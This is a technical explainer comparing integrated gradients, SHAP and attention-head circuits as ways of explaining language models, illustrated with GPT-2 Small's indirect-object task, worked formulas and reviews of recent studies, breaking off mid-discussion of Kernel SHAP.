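# Integrated Gradients and SHAP Compared with Attention-Head Circuits as Explanations of Language Models

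## What do integrated gradients, SHAP and attention-head circuits each explain?

Integrated gradients, SHAP and attention-head circuits are ways of explaining why a neural network gave a particular output. Integrated gradients and SHAP, both from 2017, usually divide the output among the inputs, so for a sentence they return one number per word. An attention-head circuit is a subset of the model's internal components, with the connections between them, that researchers have singled out as performing a task.

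Integrated gradients and SHAP, which score words, come from explainable AI, while attention-head circuits come from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network into an algorithm that a person can follow. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that these research communities have worked largely in isolation. Direct comparisons of their methods are scarce. In *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, Mahale (2026) built explanations of a language model from its attention heads and listed the lack of any comparison with integrated gradients or SHAP as a limitation.

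### The example sentence and the model

Much of the circuit literature studies how a model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Most readers would add "Mary", and so does GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called the task indirect object identification (IOI) because the missing word is the indirect object of "gave". They generated sentences of this kind from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

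The model first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Wang and colleagues used only names that are single tokens, but rarer words are split into several. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool for showing non-experts how these models work, reports that the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Each token then becomes an embedding, a long list of numbers (768 in GPT-2 Small). The embeddings pass through the model's 12 layers, each of which adds to the numbers at every token's position. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities.

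Each layer has two parts. A feed-forward network works on each position separately. Attention heads move information between positions, and GPT-2 Small has 12 in every layer, 144 in all. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, what a head adds at position $i$ is

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}.$$

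Here $x_j$ is the list of numbers at position $j$, and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight, the share of the head's attention that goes to position $j$. The shares sum to one, and a head can read only from its own position and earlier ones. The matrix $W_{OV}$, which is fixed after training, determines what the head passes on from what it reads. The attention weights therefore show where a head reads but not what it does with the information.

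Researchers usually measure performance on IOI by the logit difference, which for the example sentence is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 Small averages 3.56. Since softmax exponentiates logits, a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name's probability averages 49%, because many other words could follow "gave a drink to". Taking the difference cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as the fact that a name fits there, so the measure reflects only the model's preference between Mary and John.

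The gradient of the logit difference with respect to the embedding of "Mary" is a list of 768 slopes, one for each number in the embedding. Each slope measures how fast the logit difference would change if that number changed slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the slopes for every token, so gradients take little compute.

### Which words mattered, and which parts did the work

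Input attribution attempts to find which words mattered by giving each token a score, measured against a reference input (a neutral input that stands for the words' absence). As an invented example, suppose the logit difference is 3.4 on the example sentence and 0 on the reference input. Integrated gradients might give "Mary" +2.6, the first "John" −0.7, the second "John" +1.3, and all the other tokens a combined +0.2. These scores add up to 3.4, as the method requires.

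*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines integrated gradients as the sum of the gradients at every point along a straight line from the reference input to the actual input.

SHAP is a family of methods that approximate Shapley values, which usually take too much computation to calculate exactly. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the Shapley value from game theory. It credits each player in a team with the average change that player makes to the team's result on joining, over all the orders in which the team could assemble. When the players are words, each word gets a score. Kernel SHAP and Shapley sampling run the model on altered inputs and use only its outputs, while Deep SHAP works backwards through the network's components. The SHAP software library also includes GradientExplainer, which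 extends integrated gradients and, unlike Kernel SHAP, works only on models that have gradients to compute.

Component attribution puts the scores somewhere else, on the 144 heads, say, or on single neurons. A circuit goes a step further and claims that certain components, wired together in a certain way, carry out the task. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the example sentence has 26 heads, and they describe it as a procedure:

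1. Find the names that have appeared so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that appears twice.
3. Output the name that is left.

A list of word scores doesn't describe this procedure. A high score for the second "John" would show that the word pushed the model towards "Mary", but not whether the model used it to rule John out or in some other way. The circuit is a claim about how the model handles a whole class of sentences, so someone who wants to know which words influenced one particular output still has to work that out.

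Researchers use the same techniques to score words and to study a model's components, as Zhang and colleagues find when they sort dozens of methods by technique. Shapley values have been computed for both words and neurons. Gradients are used to score words and to estimate how much each connection between components matters. Ferrando and colleagues describe a method that uses integrated gradients to pick out the connections of a circuit. Comparing integrated gradients with circuits is therefore fair only when the integrated gradients are scoring words.

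### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest way to test whether a token or component matters is ablation, which means removing it or replacing its value and seeing how the output changes. For example, one can delete "Mary" and run the model again, although the remaining text ("When and John went to the store") is unlike most text the model has seen.

To test a head's role, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average over sentences from the same template containing three unrelated names. This average keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name occurs twice. They found that setting the output to zero instead gave noisy results. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the network may rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant.

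Activation patching is more targeted. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the method. A researcher chooses two prompts that differ in one respect, runs the model on one of them, and saves its internal values. The researcher then runs the model on the other prompt, replaces a chosen component's value with the saved one, and measures how much the output changes. This is repeated for every component of interest.

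Which components patching can find depends on the contrasting prompt. If the second "John" in the example sentence is changed to "Mary", the right answer becomes "John", and patching identifies components that carry the identity and position of the indirect object. If it is changed to "Alice" instead, no name repeats, so patching identifies components that register the repetition in the original sentence. Patching misses any component that behaves the same way on both the original and contrasting prompts, even if it contributes a lot to the answer.

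A search that patches in only one direction can miss heads that matter. Copying values from the intact prompt into the altered one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the right answer, while copying from the altered prompt into the intact one tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. If a head works only when two earlier heads both deliver the right information, restoring one of them achieves nothing because the other is still wrong, but corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If either earlier head is enough alone, restoring one repairs the output and corrupting one does no damage.

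### Attention weights, circuits and the sentences written about them

People who say that they have "explained a model by its attention" may mean quite different things. On the example sentence, head 9 in layer 9 (L9H9) of the IOI circuit puts 66.5% of its attention on "Mary" and 7.0% on "John". These attention weights are observations. Mahale also patched the head and found that, averaged over 50 prompts, this restored 17.4% of the logit difference that altering the prompt had destroyed. That result is causal evidence, the kind on which a circuit rests. A language model then turned the data into prose: "GPT-2 predicts 'Mary' because L9H9 attends to Mary with 66.5% attention". This sentence gives the attention weight as the reason and omits the patching result that would justify the "because".

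The formula above shows why an attention weight alone is poor evidence of influence. A head may attend strongly to a position but pass on almost nothing, or pass on something that doesn't affect the choice between the names. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) provides some experimental support for this on the IOI task. The researchers forced individual heads in EuroLLM 1.7B Instruct, a small multilingual model, to put 99% of their attention on a chosen position. Forcing this on heads whose attention there was already high did not generally increase the logit difference. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since a weight that starts high has little room to rise, but it does show that ranking heads by average attention is a bad way to find the ones whose adjustment would change the answer.

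Verbal explanations carry a different risk, which is that a correct and fluent one may not be based on the experiments it is supposed to summarise. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to run tests on heads and describe their roles. When they asked the underlying model about the IOI circuit without any experiments, it listed the published heads and their functions from memory. The agent must also have used its experimental results, because its accuracy dropped substantially once the researchers had blended more than about 70% scrambled data into them.

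People can also overstate what a head does. Earlier researchers labelled one head in another small model, Pythia-160M, a "previous-token head". Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 samples of ordinary text and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases.

### Faithful to what?

Explanations in such cases lack faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, even though none of the highlights would reflect the model's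 reasoning. Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore measures only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and will fail on some input.

In circuit research, "faithful" often has a narrower sense. Wang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if it can perform the task as well as the whole model when everything outside the circuit is ablated. A circuit could pass that test and still fail to match what the full model does when nothing is ablated.

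A deeper disagreement concerns what an explanation should be faithful to. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks receive the same word scores if they give the same output on every input, however differently they are built inside. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many tests of faithfulness rely on a related assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.

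For anyone interested in circuits, that assumption is hard to accept. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, compared GPT-2 Small with five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in the random seed used in training. All six were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate on IOI. The researchers replaced the outputs of a set of heads with those from a different sentence, checked whether the model's answer followed, and looked for the smallest set that reliably carried the answer across. They tried all 16,384 combinations of the 14 most influential heads in each model. GPT-2 Small needed three heads and each of the other models needed two. (These sets are far smaller than the 26-head circuit because they need only carry the answer, whereas the circuit includes the heads that work it out.)

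The counts depend on how strict the threshold is. Models with equal accuracy can also give different outputs on some inputs, so integrated gradients could still score the words differently in the six models. But if two networks give the same output on every input, integrated gradients must give them identical scores, even if their circuits differ. That is an advantage for someone who wants to know how the output depends on the words, but it means word scores can't show which heads produced "Mary".

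## How do integrated gradients score each word, and where do the scores go wrong?

A gradient covers only very slight changes to the input, whereas crediting a word requires knowing how far the output moves when the word goes from absent to present. The two can disagree completely, as Sundararajan and colleagues show with a function of one variable:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

In the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, ReLU, which many neural networks use, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. So $f$ equals $x$ until $x$ reaches 1, and stays at 1 after that. If the reference input is 0 and the actual input is 2, the output goes from 0 to 1. Since $x$ is the only input, it should get a score of 1. But the function is flat at $x = 2$, so the gradient there is 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common way of turning gradients into scores, also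 gives 0.

Researchers call this problem saturation. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), a study of methods for scoring words, notes that gradients may get close to zero in a model that fits its data well. If a classifier already gives a film review a 99.9% probability of being positive, a slight change to any word will barely move that probability, so even "wonderful" gets a tiny gradient.

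Integrated gradients measure the slope all the way from the reference to the input. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the journey and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying by the distance travelled, which is 2, gives the right score of 1. For a model with many input numbers, the score of number $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

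Here $f$ is the output to explain, such as the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". The list $x$ contains the input numbers, and $x'$ contains the corresponding numbers for the reference input. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from the reference to the actual input. The partial derivative $\partial f / \partial x_i$ is the slope of the output with respect to number $i$ at that point, and the integral averages this slope over the line. The factor in front is the change in number $i$ from the reference to the actual input.

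### What the axioms rule out

The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the output on the actual input and the output on the reference. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. When $\alpha$ increases by a tiny amount $d\alpha$, each input number $x_i$ moves by $(x_i - x'_i)\,d\alpha$, which changes the output by that amount times the slope of the output with respect to $x_i$. Adding these changes over all the input numbers and along the whole line gives the total change in the output.

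Their sensitivity axiom has two parts. First, if the input and the reference differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. Plain gradients fail this part, as the flat function shows. Second, a feature that the function doesn't depend on must get a score of zero.

Implementation invariance requires that networks with identical outputs get identical scores. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation cope with saturation but violate this requirement. Both work backwards through a network, replacing the gradient at each component with the change in the component's output divided by the change in its input. Gradients obey the chain rule, so the intermediate steps cancel and the gradient depends only on the function the whole network computes. These ratios don't generally cancel, so two networks that compute the same function by different steps can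 get different scores.

Another axiom, linearity, requires the scores for a sum of two functions to equal the sum of the scores for each function, and likewise for differences. In the example sentence, a word's score for the logit difference is therefore its score for the "Mary" logit minus its score for the "John" logit.

Sundararajan and colleagues cite a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman, from research on how to share the cost of a project, to show that the axioms lead to methods that add up gradients along some path from the reference to the input, but the path doesn't have to be a straight line. The choice of path can change which input gets the credit. Suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with both numbers at 0 in the reference, and $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$ in the input. The output rises from 0 to 1. Along the straight line, $x_1$ is always the smaller number,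 so it gets all the credit. If the path raises $x_1$ first, the output doesn't move until $x_2$ starts to rise, so $x_2$ gets all the credit. Averaging the scores from raising $x_1$ first and raising $x_2$ first gives each of them a half, which is the Shapley value. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that it is "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer to the other. They defend the straight line as the simplest path, and the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values.

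### Scoring the words of a sentence

Language models take in words, and half of a word is not a word. The method gets round this by working on embeddings. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" in GPT-2 Small, the calculation goes like this:

1. Look up the embedding of each of the 14 tokens. With 768 numbers per token, the input has 10,752 numbers.
2. Choose a reference embedding for each token, for example all zeros.
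3. Make a series of blends between the reference and the sentence, say 50, evenly spaced, with the last one being the sentence itself.
4. Run the model forwards on each blend to get the logit difference, and backwards to get its gradient.
5. Average the 50 gradients, multiply each number by the distance between its reference and actual values, and add up the 768 products that belong to each token.
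6. Check that the 14 scores add up to the logit difference on the sentence minus the logit difference on the reference.

In symbols, if token $t$ has embedding $e_t$ and reference $e'_t$, and $e$ and $e'$ stand for the whole sentence and the whole reference, its score with $m$ steps is

$$s_t = (e_t - e'_t) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{e_t} f\Big(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\Big).$$

The dot stands for multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

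Researchers still use this method. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses 50 steps from a zero reference to find which words lead two Phi-3 models to label a text "Evaluation" rather than "Deployment". The scores explain the logit difference between those two answers. The researchers also set the gradients for the instructions around each text to zero, so that only words in the text itself could score. As a result, the remaining scores no longer add up to the full change in the output.

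Fifty steps require 50 forward passes and 50 backward passes, plus one forward pass on the reference for the final check, regardless of sentence length. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) timed a forward pass at 0.069 seconds and a backward pass at 0.027 seconds for one short translation example on a single graphics card. At that rate, 50 steps take about five seconds. They explain only one output token, so explaining a 200-token answer token by token means repeating the process 200 times.

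Using steps instead of an exact integral introduces an error. On the flat function from the beginning of this section, ten steps give a score of 0.8 instead of 1, because only four of the ten points lie on the slope (software usually treats the corner as flat). A hundred steps give 0.98. Sundararajan and colleagues found that between 20 and 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the right figure, and they advise adding steps until the total is that close. For a translation system they needed 100 to 1,000, because the network was so nonlinear. Checking the total doesn't catch errors that cancel, such as one word's score being too high and another's too low by the same amount.

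Integrated gradients can reveal patterns in a model that a developer would not have thought to look for. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a model that sorts questions by the kind of answer they need. Most of the high-scoring phrases made sense, such as "how many" for questions that need a number, but the model also treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

### Compared with what?

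A different reference can give different scores for the same model and sentence. A token whose embedding equals its reference scores exactly zero, however much the model relies on it, because the formula multiplies by the difference between the two. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) makes use of this with the language model RoBERTa. It keeps the markers for the start, end and padding of a text the same in the reference as in the input, so that all the credit goes to real words.

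The reference also determines what the scores add up to. The invented scores for the example sentence added up to 3.4 because the logit difference on the reference was 0. If it had been 0.5 in favour of "Mary", the scores would add up to 2.9, and no word would get credit for the remaining 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore recommend a reference on which the output is close to zero. They add that the reference should also carry no information. Someone could doctor a picture of a microscope until the model's score for "elephant" was zero, but using that picture as the reference for a picture of an elephant would produce strange scores.

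Both conditions are hard to meet in a language model. Softmax makes the next-token probabilities sum to one, so the model predicts something even from a blank input. Vision models have the same problem. In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) gave an object-detection model an all-black image, and it still drew and labelled boxes. They conclude that one should fix the reference at the input and accept whatever output it gives, since working backwards from a desired output to an input is almost impossible. *FRInGe* (2026) instead defines the reference as a prediction, which avoids having to choose a blank input.

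For text, Sundararajan and colleagues chose the all-zero embedding as the reference. They reason that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a word with no importance would have an embedding of zero. They concede that no actual token has that embedding. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) reports no clear pattern in its integrated gradients and tentatively attributes this to the zero reference, but doesn't test another.

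An alternative reference is the mask token, which some models learn to read as a gap because they train by filling in blanks. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) recommends this token where a model has one. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, use it with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that they trained to fill in masked text. They argue that models which predict one token after another have no such reference, because these models never learned to read zeros or padding tokens as missing information. GPT-2 Small is one of these models, so a mask reference isn't available for the example sentence. Steerling-8B saw masks and words in training but not the mixtures of the two that lie on the path from mask to word, so Madsen and colleagues go too far when they say that the path runs through states the model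 saw in training.

Studies of large language models have no standard baseline. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods of steering models, uses the embedding of a single space. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses the default baseline in Captum, a software library, for integrated gradients. For a related method that scores a model's layers, it replaces every token with token number 0. That token varies with the model's vocabulary, and in GPT-2's it is an exclamation mark. A space or an exclamation mark is at least in the model's vocabulary, but a sentence made of 14 of them is hardly neutral text.

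*FRInGe* describes a method called expected gradients, which samples many references from a dataset and averages the resulting scores, so that the outcome doesn't depend on a single reference. The scores then add up to the difference between the output on the sentence and the average output on the references. This takes more computation, and it makes the explanation a comparison with typical text rather than with no text.

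The reference is perhaps best treated as part of the question, like the contrasting prompt in activation patching. Suppose the reference is the same sentence with the second "John" changed to "Mary". The other 13 of the 14 tokens are the same in both sentences, so they score zero, and the second "John" gets credit for the whole change in the logit difference. With a zero reference, the second "John" shares the credit with "Mary" and everything else. Both sets of scores are correct, but readers need to know which reference the researcher used to interpret them.

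### Points between words

Even with a good reference, nearly every point on the line is an input the model was never trained on. The midpoint between zero and "Mary" is a list of 768 numbers that belongs to no token, and the gradient there may reflect the network's arbitrary behavior on meaningless inputs.

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replace the straight line with a path that stays near real words. Their algorithm starts from the word in the sentence and picks one of its nearest neighbours in the embedding space. It then adjusts any number in the neighbour's embedding that would take the path away from the reference, and repeats the process from there. On DistilBERT, a small model used here to classify film reviews as positive or negative, one version of this method cut the average distance between points on the path and the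 nearest real word from 0.344 to 0.229. The new scores were also better at finding words that mattered, since deleting the 20% of words with the highest scores lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.310, compared with 0.248 for ordinary integrated gradients. Sanyal and Ren report an improvement in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

Their other results make it less clear that being close to real words is the reason. In the ninth combination, RoBERTa on IMDB reviews, the same version moved the path closer to real words, but deleting the top words had less effect than before (0.198 against 0.226). Across all nine, the correlation between distance and one of their measures of quality averaged only 0.32 and ranged from −0.68 to 1.00. On DistilBERT with IMDB reviews, picking stepping stones at random from the whole vocabulary achieved about 90% of the improvement on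 that measure. Adding points to a path made the integral more accurate, reducing the error in the total of the scores from 4.9% to 1.9%, but the quality of the scores got slightly worse.

A path through real words may change the sentence's meaning, because it can swap several words at once. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* raises this objection and instead moves one word at a time, keeping the rest of the sentence fixed. Each word then needs its own path, so a sentence of 14 tokens with 50 steps per path takes 700 forward and backward passes. This also undermines the reason for using a path, because by completeness the numbers for each word add up to the output on the full sentence minus the output with that word masked, which two forward passes would measure directly. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) returns to a path near real words and reports better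 results than earlier methods on almost all its measures for sentiment classification and question answering.

The clearest demonstration of harm comes from chemistry. *WOMBAT* (2026) tests scoring methods on molecules for which the atoms that matter are known in advance. In one test, integrated gradients gave credit to a carbon atom that had no bearing on the answer, a mistake the researchers traced to the path. When they blended that atom's description from one state to another, the prediction fell to zero partway, and the atom picked up large gradients near that drop. The model was reacting to a blended description that no real atom could have. Word embeddings are less rigid than descriptions of atoms, so the effect may be milder in text.

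The scores are often adequate even when the path moves away from real data, as every path in a high-dimensional space does, according to *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026), a paper on models of genetic data. It proposes measuring how much of the path lies away from real data, whether the gradients are less stable there than on a path that stays close to the data, and whether the two paths give different scores. If the gradients are about equally stable, leaving the data doesn't matter for that model. A similar check on a language model would be better evidence than arguing from principle about whether leaving the data spoils the scores.

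### Adding up 768 numbers

Each token's score is a sum of 768 products, some positive and some negative. A token with +3.0 from some dimensions and −2.9 from others scores 0.1, the same as a token that the model hardly uses. *AxBench* avoids this cancellation by summing absolute values, and Liu and colleagues use the norm of the products instead of their sum.

Both remedies lose information. In the invented example from the previous section, the first "John" scored −0.7 because it pushed the model away from "Mary". Without the minus sign, it would look like support for "Mary", and the scores would no longer add up to a meaningful total. The axes of an embedding space are also largely a matter of convention, so they shouldn't affect a word's score. Rotating them changes the total of the absolute values but leaves the plain sum the same.

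The cancellation can also be real. If a name raises the logit difference through some heads and lowers it by the same amount through others, its net effect on the output is zero, and a score near zero is correct. Finding the opposing effects requires looking inside the model.

### Does the path help in current language models?

With a zero reference and a single step, integrated gradients reduce to the gradient at the actual sentence multiplied by the embedding. This is the "input × gradient" method, which fails on the flat function. Comparing its scores with those from the full path shows what the rest of the path contributes.

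Liu and colleagues made this comparison on six language models, using 20 steps. The models predicted the last word of a story passage in one dataset, LAMBADA, and the last word of a translation from German in the other. Liu and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens by setting their embeddings to zero, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. A larger drop means that the method found tokens that mattered more.

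| Model | LAMBADA, integrated gradients | LAMBADA, input × gradient | Translation, integrated gradients | Translation, input × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.69 | 1.12 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.71 | 1.72 | 1.36 | 1.35 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.69 | 1.56 | 0.87 | 1.36 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.34 | 1.17 |

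The other 19 points on the path made the results worse in six of the 12 cases, made almost no difference in five, and helped in one. Liu and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the early part of the path, where the embeddings are close to zero and unlike any real text. They think it involves attention sinks, which are tokens, often at the very start of a text, that draw a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. Step error may also contribute, since 20 steps is the fewest that Sundararajan and colleagues suggest and far fewer than they needed for translation.

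Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, also report poor results for integrated gradients. They put an irrelevant piece of a story before a science passage, asked a question about the passage, and checked where the scores fell. On four models, integrated gradients gave more weight to the story than to the relevant words. This evidence is weaker than it appears because two other language models decided which words were relevant, so the test partly measures plausibility. The reported numbers are also odd. The scores are supposed to add up to 1, and the paper's proposed method gives no negative scores, so its result could not exceed 1. Yet the paper reports results as high as 5.10.

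*Jacobian Scopes* and *HETA* each propose a rival to integrated gradients. Integrated gradients did better in *GrAInS* (2025), which uses word scores to decide how to steer a model's behaviour. *GrAInS* compared the method with plain gradients and with gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input, and found integrated gradients the most reliable, both for language models and for models that also take images.

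The results also depend on what replaces the deleted words. When Liu and colleagues repeated their test with padding tokens instead of zeros, integrated gradients and input × gradient came within 0.01 of each other on all the Qwen and Gemma models. The large gaps on Gemma disappeared, including the one in favour of integrated gradients. Input × gradient kept its lead only on the two Llama models.

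## How does SHAP score each word, and where do the scores go wrong?

The Shapley method switches each word fully on or off, so its inputs consist of real words, with some of the sentence missing, rather than the blended embeddings used by integrated gradients. A word's score is the average change in the model's output when that word is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the words.

Take an invented game with three players from the example sentence: "Mary" (A), the first "John" (B) and the second "John" (C). The other words are always present. Write $v(S)$ for the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" when only the words in $S$ are present, and suppose it takes these values:

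| Words present | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 3 |

Three words can join in six orders:

| Order | "Mary" | First "John" | Second "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +1 | −1 | +3 |
| A, C, B | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B, A, C | +1 | −1 | +3 |
| B, C, A | +5 | −1 | −1 |
| C, A, B | +2 | +1 | 0 |
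| C, B, A | +5 | −2 | 0 |
| **Average** | **2.5** | **−0.5** | **1** |

The changes in each row add up to 3, so the averages do too. The second "John" adds 3 when it completes the sentence, as expected if the model rules out a repeated name, but it subtracts 1 when it joins only the other "John". Its score of 1 is an average over both situations.

Leave-one-out, which deletes one word at a time from the full sentence, gives different scores: 5 for "Mary", 1 for the first "John" and 3 for the second. They add up to 9, three times the output. The first "John" has a positive score here but a negative SHAP score, because adding it raises the output when all the other words are present but lowers it in four of the six orders.

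Many orders put the same words ahead of a given word, so the usual formula groups them:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ words, $S$ runs over every subset without word $i$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before $i$.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953 and showed that only one way of dividing the total meets certain conditions. Players who contribute equally to every group get equal scores, a player who never contributes gets zero, and when two games are added together, each player's scores are added too. Lundberg and Lee justified SHAP with a different list. Its main condition, consistency, is that a word's score must not fall if the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before, whichever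 other words are present. They thought this made the equal-treatment condition redundant. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample, a method that adds players in a single fixed order and credits each with what it adds to the total. This method meets Lundberg and Lee's conditions, but for a product of three numbers that are all 1, with 0 standing for absence, it gives the last number all the credit, while the Shapley value gives each number a third.

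### What does it mean for a word to be absent?

SHAP treats words like members of a team and measures how the output changes when some are absent, but a language model still needs a sequence of tokens as input. Researchers can delete a word, replace it with a stand-in, or fill the gap with words from other texts and average the outputs. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) uses padding tokens as stand-ins and describes this as common practice.

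Each choice changes $v$, and therefore the scores. Deleting a word moves every later word to a new position. Deleting the final "to" also makes the model predict what follows "gave a drink" instead of "gave a drink to". Padding keeps the positions but gives GPT-2 input unlike its training data.

Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the output one would expect on average, knowing only the words in $S$:

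$$v(S) = E\big[f(z) \mid z_S = x_S\big].$$

Here $x$ is the input to explain and $z$ is a text drawn from the data. When no words are known, this is the model's average output, so the scores add up to the actual output minus that average.

Suppose a toy classifier outputs 1 if a text contains "Hong" and 0 otherwise. Half of all texts contain "Hong Kong", and neither word ever appears without the other. For a text that contains both, three meanings of absence give three answers:

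| How to fill in an absent word | "Hong" | "Kong" |
|---|---|---|
| Use a reference text with neither word | 1 | 0 |
| Draw from all texts, ignoring the words kept | 0.5 | 0 |
| Draw only from texts that contain the words kept | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last row follows Lundberg and Lee's definition. "Kong" gets credit because "Hong" can be inferred from it, although the classifier doesn't use "Kong". Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes that didn't use seven of its ten inputs. The conditional definition gave each of those seven a nonzero score. They conclude that, with so many versions in use, the uniqueness of the Shapley value is meaningless as an argument for any one of them.

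The definition also requires averaging over texts that share some of the example sentence's tokens in the same places, but hardly any other text shares ten of its 14. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if none of an input's values occurs anywhere else in the data, every feature gets the same score, whatever the model does. Another language model can generate plausible replacements for the missing tokens, but the scores then depend on that model too.

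In practice, Kernel SHAP fills gaps with values from the data regardless of which words are kept, as in the middle row, so it doesn't follow the definition. *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for computing the conditional version, calls these marginal Shapley values and warns that they can mislead when features depend strongly on one another. *Shapley in Context* (2026) defends the single reference, applying it to language models that read financial text and showing that it satisfies axioms based on expert knowledge of the field. A single reference is also easy to state, which matters to anyone interpreting the scores.

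### Kernel SHAP, Deep SHAP and GradientSHAP

A sentence of $n$ words has $2^n$ subsets. The example's 14 tokens have 16,384. At the 0.069 seconds that Liu and colleagues measured for one forward pass, running them all one by one would take 19 minutes. Thirty tokens would take more than two years. Hence the approximations:

| Method | What it estimates | Uses gradients? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | Shapley values | No | $2^n$ forward passes |
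| Shapley sampling | Shapley values | No | About $n$ forward passes per sampled order |
| Kernel SHAP | Shapley values | No | One forward pass per sampled subset |
| Deep SHAP | Shapley values of small components, chained together | A modified kind | One forward and one backward pass per reference |
| GradientSHAP | Integrated gradients averaged over references | Yes | One forward and one backward pass per sampled point |

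For the first three methods, averaging over 100 fillings of the gaps multiplies the cost by 100.

Shapley sampling adds the words of the sentence in random orders. A hundred orders for the example take about 1,400 passes. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error takes four times as many orders.

Kernel SHAP turns the problem into a regression. It looks for scores such that adding up the scores of the words in $S$ comes as close as possible to $v(S) - v(\varnothing)$, while the total for the full sentence must match exactly. Each subset's squared error has the weight

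$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

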